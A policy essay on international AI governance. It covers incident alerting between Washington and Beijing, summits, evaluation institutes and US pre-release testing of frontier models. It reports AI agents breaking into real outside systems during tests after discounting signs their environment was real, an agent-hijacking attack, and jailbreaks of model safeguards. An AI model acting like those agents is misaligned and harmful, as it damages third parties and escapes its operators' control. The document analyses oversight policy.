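The following incident is invented. An American developer is testing an agent's hacking skills in what its engineers believe is a closed environment. The environment has an open internet connection, and the agent gets into the scheduling system of a container port in China. The durations are fairly optimistic assumptions.

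| Hour | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The agent enters the port's system. |
| 2 | The cranes stop. The port's operator alerts the Chinese authorities. |
| 3 | Chinese investigators trace the traffic to servers that an American company rents. |
| 7 | The developer's monitoring software flags unusual traffic, and an engineer stops the test. |
| 11 | The developer's security team matches its logs to the port and knows that its model was responsible. |
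| 17 | After talking to its lawyers and chief executive, the developer calls CAISI and CISA. |
| 25 | The agencies finish checking the developer's account. Intelligence officials confirm that no American operation is under way in the same network. |
| 29 | The Treasury secretary consults the White House and approves a message. |
| 30 | Beijing receives the alert. |

Chinese officials have known for 27 hours that something on American servers stopped one of their ports, and they have heard nothing from Washington. Detection took seven hours, the developer's inquiry and decision another ten, and the government's work thirteen. The check at hour 25 for American intelligence activity in the same network is easy to overlook, but skipping it would be risky. If the Treasury told Beijing that the intrusion was an accident and an American intelligence agency turned out to be in that network, China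 would have little reason to believe the next alert.

The developer in this example called the government voluntarily. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, would not have required it to call so soon. The law gives the developer of a frontier model 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Counting from hour 11, the 15-day deadline falls more than two weeks after the cranes stopped. The 24-hour deadline falls at hour 35, five hours after Beijing received the alert in the table.

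The stopped port might not count as a critical safety incident. The definition covers death or physical injury caused by loss of control of a model or unauthorised access to its weights. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, for which the law sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, and a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that stops cranes for a day without hurting anyone probably meets none of these conditions.

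The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has shorter deadlines. Developers that sign it promise an initial report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The deadline is ten days for deaths and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. The port can restart its cranes, so the five-day deadline is more likely to apply, and the report would be due to the European Commission's AI Office at hour 131. But the Code may not cover a research model that the developer has never offered in Europe.

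Legislators wrote both sets of rules to help regulators learn from incidents and supervise companies, and the deadlines are reasonable for that. But neither requires the developer to tell the federal government, which is the only party that can send the alert. California's emergency office may forward a report to the federal government but doesn't have to. China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, require much faster reporting, within one hour for a serious incident at critical infrastructure and within four hours for most other network operators. In an incident like this one, the Chinese government would therefore probably know about the damage long before the US government knew about the cause.

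The quickest improvement would be to require developers, or have them firmly commit, to call one federal desk within an hour or two of discovering that a model has entered a foreign system. In the example, that would save about four or five hours. Letting China ask a question at hour 3 could save more, because CISA could then call the American company four hours before the company's own software raised the alarm.

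### The incidents of July to September 2026

The invented case resembles real ones. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt to conceal their actions. Meta and Google then confirmed similar events. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) describes Meta's case, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the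 systems of three companies.

Under a damage threshold, probably none of these intrusions called for an alert to Beijing, since they were serious for the companies affected but hardly national security events. Under a misreading threshold, the answer depends on where the systems were. An intrusion into an ordinary American company gives China nothing to misread, but the same intrusion into a Chinese bank would have justified an immediate alert, even if the model had only looked around. A model with an open internet connection can reach a company in Shanghai as easily as one in Chicago, so whether an intrusion calls for an alert under this threshold may depend on luck.

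The malicious package is the hardest of these cases. Programmers in any country can download software from a public repository, and a Chinese company that found the package might well suspect an American operation. But a message to Beijing would have been a poor way to protect users, because the repository's operators could remove the package and warn everyone who had downloaded it, in China and elsewhere. An alert between governments would have been useful only to explain that the upload was an accident.

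OpenAI's models were involved in two other incidents. In July a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source AI, according to Lim and Kok. Chinese developers distribute many of their open-weight models there, so if the agents had altered any files, the effects could have spread through both countries' industries. Of all the summer's incidents, this one most warranted an alert. In June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The government with a right to prompt warning was Australia's, which is not part of a channel between Washington and Beijing.

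In every case, the company that ran the model was the best source for the explanation. A Treasury official could have sent an alert only after that company had noticed the incident and called. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore expects the alert line to be easily achievable as a confidence-building measure, a modest step that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting either side's capabilities. But he doubts whether the two governments will use it effectively, and Lim and Kok identify the private sector as a missing element. The incidents support that concern. Anthropic, Meta and Google all confirmed what had happened, but publicly and on their own schedules. A public statement can reassure Beijing after the event but is little help to an official who has to decide that night whether an attack is under way.

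### Would anyone send a warning, or believe it?

A government might keep quiet because a warning reveals weaknesses. China would learn from an alert about the port that an American developer had failed to isolate a dangerous test, and roughly how long it took to notice. Repeated alerts would show which developers have poor security. An alert reveals fairly little if the victim has already found the intrusion, because Chinese investigators can learn much of this from their own logs, and a short message that leaves out the method adds little to that.

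The objection is much stronger when someone steals a model's weights. If criminals have copied an American frontier model, American officials who warn Beijing also reveal that the model has been stolen and that Chinese intelligence might be able to obtain it too. They would have good reason to hesitate, even though the theft could endanger both countries. They might wait until the criminals had used the model against Chinese targets, or warn only about the kind of attack to expect. The two governments could probably agree to report accidents that reach the other's territory long before they agreed to report such thefts.

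The other problem is that the receiving government may not believe the message. A government that had deliberately attacked the port could send the same message and blame a runaway agent, so a bare statement that "this was an accident" should not persuade anyone.

A message is more convincing if the receiver can check its details. If the American message lists server addresses that Chinese investigators have not yet found, and traffic from those servers stops when the message said it would, the Chinese side has some evidence of good faith. A warning that arrives before any accusation also looks less like an excuse. Such a warning gives the receiver a reason to wait a few hours before acting, but it does not prove that the intrusion was unintended, since an attacker could also supply accurate addresses and stop on schedule.

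Sun argues that the two countries don't need to trust each other before setting up the line, only to recognise that they share vulnerabilities. That is enough to set it up, but in a real emergency the official who reads a message also has to think it might be true. The easiest way to build that confidence is to begin with minor incidents, where an honest report does the sender little harm and the receiver can check it afterwards. Kimmel proposes that the governments discuss incidents they have already observed and what they learned from them, which would be a natural place to start. The cases from the summer of 2026 are already public, so American officials could go through them with their Chinese counterparts without revealing anything new.

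## Summits, safety institutes and the United Nations

Most governments have no frontier developers and no place on the alert line between Washington and Beijing. They depend on channels with a wider membership to influence how other countries manage the risks. None of these channels can stop a developer from releasing a model, and they differ in what they produce.

| Venue | Who takes part | United States | China | Main products so far |
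|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | 28 countries and the EU signed at the first, more than 80 countries at the fourth | Signed three of four declarations | Signed three of four declarations | Company pledges, a scientific report |
| Network of AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Member | Not a member | Joint tests, guidance on testing |
| UN panel and dialogue | Open to all 193 member states | Took part at working level | Took part | A scientific assessment, a summary of discussions |
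| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding states, with others joining since | Not a member | Founder and host | A founding agreement |
| G7 | Seven large democracies and the EU | Member | Not a member | Joint statements |

### How a summit gets promises from companies

The British government held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China and 27 other signatories agreed that frontier AI could cause serious harm through misuse or "unintended issues of control" (Wasil and Durgin, 2024, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*). The governments also commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*. According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated someone to its advisory panel, but the experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its content. Governments therefore got a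 common body of evidence without having to negotiate each finding.

Four developers agreed at Bletchley to open their models to testing before release. Nearly six months later, three of them had still not given the UK's institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

For the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments obtained a promise that outsiders could check. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Summits suit this kind of bargain because the host wants an achievement to announce, companies that want to meet ministers do not want to be missing from the list, and the next summit provides a deadline. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia,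 the American start-up Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai joined on 7 February 2025, bringing the total to twenty. The Paris summit opened three days later, so the four had little time to write a framework on schedule.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, contains eight commitments. Signatories promised to assess a model's risks before releasing it and, "as appropriate", during training. They also promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how they chose them, and decide in advance what to do if a model crossed one. They agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not bring the risk back below the threshold.

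Each company sets its own thresholds, so two signatories can keep the promise while accepting very different levels of danger. Companies also agreed to share details too sensitive to publish with "trusted actors", including the government of the country where they are headquartered. Google would share them with the US government, and Zhipu with the Chinese government. This arrangement matters more for countries without frontier developers, whose governments may well see only the public version.

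Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the sixteen original signatories, which also included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and firms from Canada, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list, but DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a domestic pledge in December 2024 that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found strongly similar to the Seoul text. Chinese developers were apparently willing to make such commitments, though many preferred to make them domestically.

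### What the signatories did next

The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, checked the original sixteen companies when the deadline passed and found that most, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept the promise, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Nine months later, eight of the twenty signatories still had not published a framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all three Chinese signatories among the eight.

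The other twelve companies published frameworks of uneven quality. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored each one against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means much of the shortfall comes from not doing things that at least one competitor already does.

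The companies did not promise in Seoul to meet the standards of a nuclear operator, so these scores do not measure compliance with the Seoul text, but two of the findings do bear on what the companies signed. The commitments say it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, yet every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it relied on words like "severe" without any measurable condition. Signatories also promised to explain publicly why they changed their approach, but Stelling and colleagues found revisions that weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification. Several companies measured risk relative to what competitors had already released, which could allow the whole industry to lower its standards together.

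The researchers assessed documents, so a company may be more or less careful in practice than its framework suggests. Still, a vague framework makes it hard for outsiders to hold a company to its promises, because they can't tell what would count as breaking them.

The pledge has probably had its largest effect through legislation. The summit made frameworks normal enough for legislators to build on. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million if they violate their own. But these fines also give companies' lawyers a reason to keep the frameworks vague.

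### After Seoul

In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU, but not China, said they would try to develop shared risk thresholds in time for the Paris summit, according to the law firm Freshfields. Shared thresholds would have fixed the largest weakness in the company pledges, but the Paris declaration contained none. The French hosts gave more attention to investment and public benefit. China signed the declaration, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), while the United States and Britain refused.

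The United States rejoined the signatories at the fourth summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries, including China, endorsed the summit's declaration, partly because it was general and voluntary and required less of them than earlier ones had. Companies there pledged to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. These pledges are useful, especially for a country like India, but they have little to do with deciding when a model is too dangerous to release.

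In November 2026 a group of governments and companies returned to the original subject with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere among the developers that joined. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) reaffirms the signatories' common responsibility for AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". Experience from Seoul suggests that such declarations are most useful when they commit a company to producing a specific document by a specific date.

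### The network of institutes

Governments that want to check companies' claims need people who can test models. Several countries have set up institutes for this since 2023, and in November 2024 they formed a network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

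The network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Members renamed it at a meeting in San Diego, where Britain also became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name suits an American administration that dislikes talk of AI safety, and the network's narrow technical focus may have helped to keep the United States involved. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses CAISI, said CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

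In 2025 Singapore's institute led one of the network's joint tests, which examined whether a model's safeguards work equally well in different languages. Participants from Japan, Kenya, France and other members translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages, including Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts were designed to get two open-weight models to help with violent or non-violent crime, invade someone's privacy or infringe copyright. Some used jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around safeguards. Human reviewers and another language model judged the answers.

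The safeguards' effectiveness varied with the language and the type of harm. The automated judge was also less reliable in some languages, so a tester who used it alone could have judged a model safe because of a grading error. An institute with native speakers is well placed to find such a problem, which a developer in California might easily miss. Kenya has no frontier developer, but its participation improved the test. However, both models were open-weight, so the exercise gave the smaller members no access to unreleased models.

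In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first best-practice guidance, for independent evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the advice. It covers choosing suitable benchmarks, recording test settings, and capability elicitation, which means trying to get a model's best performance. Poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless. If two governments test the same model with different settings, they can also get different results and end up arguing about the method instead of the risk.

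China's absence is the main gap in the network. Wasil and Durgin noted in 2024 that China had not announced plans for a safety institute. That is no longer much of an obstacle, because in February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association to represent the country in such exchanges. MacCarthy and Schonander call the exclusion unfortunate. Members can still test Chinese open-weight models without China's help, and Chinese evaluators can read the network's guidance. But the two sides do not work through disagreements about test results together, which they would need to do before either could rely on the other's tests.

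### The United Nations in 2026

The UN has separated the scientific work from the political discussion. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved their appointment by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July and plans a full one for 2027.

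According to the United Nations (2026), the panel warned that safeguards are not keeping pace with capabilities, and that by the time the evidence of a danger is clear it may be too late to act. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites the panel report's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. The panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. That probably makes the report easier for rival governments to accept, but it also makes it easier for them not to act on it.

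Governments discussed the report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6–7 July. All 193 UN member states could attend and 163 sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The dialogue ended without a negotiated agreement, but its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, summarized where they thought views were converging. Their four points, listed in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, concern the promise and risks of AI, unequal access to computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation. These points seem very unlikely to change how any government treats a frontier model.

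In the consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help with infrastructure, skills and institutions. Most other groups put safety first. For a government with few data centres and AI specialists, being left behind is a more immediate problem than losing control of a model. The two priorities overlap, because a country without trained investigators cannot work out whether an AI system has attacked its power grid or malfunctioned.

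Tanner and colleagues summarise a closed discussion of the summer's meetings. Some participants thought the Geneva meeting had given developing countries their first real chance to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract. The dialogue's mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

### China's organisation and the G7's plans

China has created its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. The members include Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*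 reports that eight more countries soon followed, but that the organisation had not yet settled its leadership.

China presents the organisation as a way for countries to build their own AI capacity. Participants in the discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues called it more of an optics exercise and said that few African countries had joined, although ten of the 29 countries that joined are African, which is a substantial share. They also complained that it lacked clear commitments, which is a more convincing criticism. China could still make the organisation attractive by offering members computing power or training, which the UN has little money to provide.

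The G7, by contrast, has the advantages of being small and rich and of including the United States, home to most of the leading developers. At its June 2026 summit in Évian, France, heads of government met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The leaders agreed to share data and "impartial evaluations" and to work on common methods for assessing models, according to *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026).

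Sam Altman of OpenAI called for an international forum to set accepted standards for testing. Dario Amodei proposed cooperation on access to frontier models and a trade in chips that excluded China, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argues that governments should accept the companies' offer only if they and civil society help write the standards and can enforce them. This condition is sensible because companies that write their own standards also decide how strict those standards are.

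The idea of a new AI safety organisation is still under discussion. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in September that he had talked to his counterparts about it (CP24, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). G7 digital ministers met online on 20 October, and the chair's statement mentioned a high-level expert group as an option (春夏冬, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, 2026, in Japanese).

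### Should there be global rules?

Donald Trump said at the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Two months earlier, he had written that his own leadership and regulatory authority were enough protection, as the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* reports.

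This position has better arguments behind it than confidence in one president. A treaty among 193 states would probably take even longer to negotiate than one between two, and American courts would be more likely than Chinese courts to enforce it. Most of the states voting on the rules would lose nothing if a release were delayed. MacCarthy and Schonander, who favour cooperation with China, also think any global forum on AI risk should stay strictly non-regulatory.

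The main argument for global rules is that people everywhere bear the risks while a few companies and two governments make the decisions. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Geneva meeting that an experiment was under way on whole societies "without a plan and without consent". In Shanghai in July, Xi Jinping called for shared rules and technical standards, although he has an interest in rules that a Shanghai organisation would help to write. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which scientists and political figures launched in September 2025, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. With less than a month left, no agreement is in sight.

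American policy already affects other countries. When the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June, days before the Évian summit, the company shut them down worldwide without notice. Bitter describes how this strengthened other G7 members' wish to depend less on American technology. The order may have been justified, but close allies had no part in the decision, and countries outside the G7 have even less influence. Most of those countries were also outside Project Glasswing, although attackers with a model like Claude Mythos could strike in any country.

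That gives the excluded countries a strong claim to be heard, but a seat at UN talks in Geneva gives them little control over an AI company in San Francisco. They could get more from narrower arrangements, such as a right to be warned promptly when a model enters their systems, or help testing the models their hospitals and banks already use. The institutes' network could provide some of that help without a treaty, if its members agreed to admit more countries like Kenya.

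## How governments consult developers

A government that wants to test an unreleased model has to get access from the company that trained it. The United States and Britain rely on the company's consent. The European Union involved developers in drafting a code that fills in the details of a binding law. China requires companies to test and register their services under standards that company engineers help write. In June 2026, the US government forced a developer to withdraw two models within hours. Since then, American developers have had to consider what might happen if they refuse a request.

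### A pre-release test, step by step

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American testing agreements in August 2024, with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026. By then, CAISI had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk.

The developer first gives CAISI access to the model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. If a model with working safeguards refuses to write an attack program, the testers still don't know whether it could write one for somebody who got past the safeguards. They therefore need the unprotected model to find out what it can do, as well as the finished product to find out how hard it is to misuse.

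CAISI's staff run the tests, and specialists from other agencies can take part. Those specialists also give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group CAISI convenes on the national security risks of AI. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, where evaluators can use questions that contain secrets. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

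The testers then report their findings to the developer. In September 2025, OpenAI said that CAISI had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on its user's behalf, and had combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents. The attack worked about half the time and let an attacker take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had early access to the product but attacked the released version, so customers were briefly exposed to the flaws before anyone had found them.

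The developer decides whether to release the model. CAISI can recommend a delay but cannot order one, and its position in the government is not secure. According to the Asia Society, the White House forced out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days in April 2026 because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations. Under this arrangement, a developer can still learn what is wrong with its model, but the public and other governments cannot.

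Britain's AI Security Institute follows much the same procedure. It asks for early access, tests both the model and its safeguards, reports back to the developer and has no power over the release. In 2024 it and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it. The testers found that publicly known jailbreaks defeated the built-in safeguards in most cases. The institute also gives away its evaluation software, Inspect, so outsiders can repeat some of its methods.

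The two institutes differ more in their governments' power over developers. Britain has little power over companies in California, so its institute depends on being useful to them. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces export controls. A developer that shows CAISI an unprotected model therefore reveals weaknesses to a department that can restrict its business. That could make developers less open, although all five companies have signed.

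### Testing for nuclear secrets

A company cannot easily check whether its model reveals nuclear secrets, because most of its employees cannot legally see them. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which has access to them, began its classified work with Anthropic in 2024. The pilot ran until February 2025 and covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic did not disclose the findings.

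After a year of attacking the models, the NNSA wrote a list of signs that a conversation might concern nuclear weapons development rather than energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read. Anthropic built a classifier from the list and generated hundreds of artificial test prompts to avoid showing the agency its users' conversations. The NNSA checked the results, and the two repeated the process to make the classifier more precise.

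Anthropic reports that in preliminary tests the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Since every error was a missed harmful prompt, these figures imply that almost three quarters of the test prompts were harmful. In real use nearly all conversations are harmless, so the lack of false alarms on perhaps a hundred harmless prompts is weak evidence of how often the classifier would raise them among millions of users. After deployment, the classifier did flag some harmless conversations about news from the Middle East, but a second step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know that it was running.

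Anthropic promised in August 2025 to share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* describes a programme that aims to develop shared evaluations and safeguards for nuclear risks. But the Forum has acknowledged uncertainty about which safeguards developers should build, partly because nuclear information is so sensitive. No other developer appears to have announced that it uses the classifier. A company that wanted to build its own would probably need the NNSA's help as well as Anthropic's method.

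Because the partnership was voluntary, it was also vulnerable to an unrelated dispute between Anthropic's leaders and the administration. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Energy Department began reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic. Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the review could affect the nuclear work.

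### The executive order of June 2026

The Trump administration had promised to leave AI companies alone, but it changed its approach because of Claude Mythos. In late April 2026, White House officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for oversight, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). In May, the president abruptly postponed signing a draft order that would have asked for access to models 90 days before release. The order he signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days, according to Tom's Hardware.

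The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets out the procedure. Government agencies create a classified set of tests (a benchmark) to measure how good a model is at hacking and related cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), in consultation with other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building will qualify. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together.

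The 30 days therefore come before a limited release, and the public may have to wait longer. The partners could include operators of power grids or banks, who would use the time to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Early access is also commercially valuable, so whoever helps choose the partners can favour some companies.

The order explicitly rules out a mandatory licence. It also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead the work and consult the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. This gives the decision to agencies with more power and more knowledge of cyberattacks, but less experience of testing frontier models.

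### When the government gave an order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order and well before the agencies had to finish the procedure. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive work. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's institute and private testers helped attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, none of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour.

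At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using either model. The ban included Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationalities, so it cut off access for all users.

Amazon researchers had caused the alarm by getting past Fable 5's safeguards and making it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model had written code that demonstrated an attack. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. He described the danger as the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and involved minor flaws that other models could also find.

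Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could produce the same attack demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is correct, taking Fable 5 away denied attackers very little. But Anthropic chose the comparison and had a large commercial interest in the result. The test also covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so it cannot show what else someone might have found with the same technique. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, which makes the government's side even harder to assess.

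The legal basis was also uncertain. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the department probably relied on its power to impose an export licence requirement on a company by letter, without public consultation. Under the same regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The government had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. Someone who uses a model over the internet does not receive a copy of it, and export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of online software. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it. An essay in the Harvard Law Review also calls the law a strained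 fit.

The two sides settled without a court ruling. Anthropic and the government developed a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. According to the company, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure operators use Mythos 5 again. Four days later it withdrew the licence requirement for both models. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) describes the letter that ended the 18-day standoff. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July, and Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations.

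Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government evaluators, computing power for their tests and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks. These new commitments are useful, and the company says that some of them build on earlier work. But Anthropic was not in a strong position to refuse, because the government had just switched off its best products.

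An order can take effect within hours, which would matter a great deal if a model were helping attackers to disable a power grid. This order shut out defenders and ordinary customers as well as attackers, and officials still had to consult Anthropic's engineers to solve the problem. The earlier testing had not prevented the dispute, because the two sides had not agreed how serious a jailbreak must be before the government steps in. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much capability they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they enable, how much work an attack takes and how easily someone could discover them. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would have scored low at least on added capability.

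### The voluntary system after Fable 5

OpenAI was the next company to receive a request. In late June the administration asked it to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and proposed to approve access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI had planned a general launch, but on 26 June it instead gave the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. On 8 July the administration approved a wider release, and the model reached the public the next day. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that on 21 July Google said it had also given the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

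The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this amounts to licensing. OpenAI agreed to the delay two weeks after the government had punished its rival, so its consent is weak evidence that it felt free to refuse. However, the wait lasted less than two weeks, and the administration does not seem to have permanently blocked any model. Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a compulsory permit scheme with no plausible basis in statute. That gives developers some protection, but a developer that sues may lose months of sales, and models go out of date within months. The threat of an order can therefore be effective even if a court would eventually overturn the order.

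In early August officials finished the detailed framework that the June order required. They reviewed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies on 4 August, but had still not published it when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) discussed it on 13 October. Only the benchmark and the threshold for coverage are classified, but an official told The Next Web that leaving the other parts unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

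There is a reasonable case for keeping the threshold secret, since publishing it could reveal what the NSA thinks attackers can and cannot do. That argument does not apply to the rules on confidentiality, how long a review may take or how a company can object to a decision. Outsiders who do not know the procedure cannot tell whether officials treat two developers alike.

The framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and has no clear definition of "state of the art". The government would have difficulty getting early access to Chinese open-weight models even if the framework covered them, but American companies also release open-weight models. Pre-release testing is most valuable for open-weight models because nobody can recall them after release.

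### Brussels and Beijing

The EU consulted developers about the rules themselves. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks but leaves most of the detail to a Code of Practice. In September 2024 the European Commission's AI Office brought together nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. Independent experts chaired four working groups and wrote the code. They published drafts in November, December and March, took comments on each, and finished on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the deadline.

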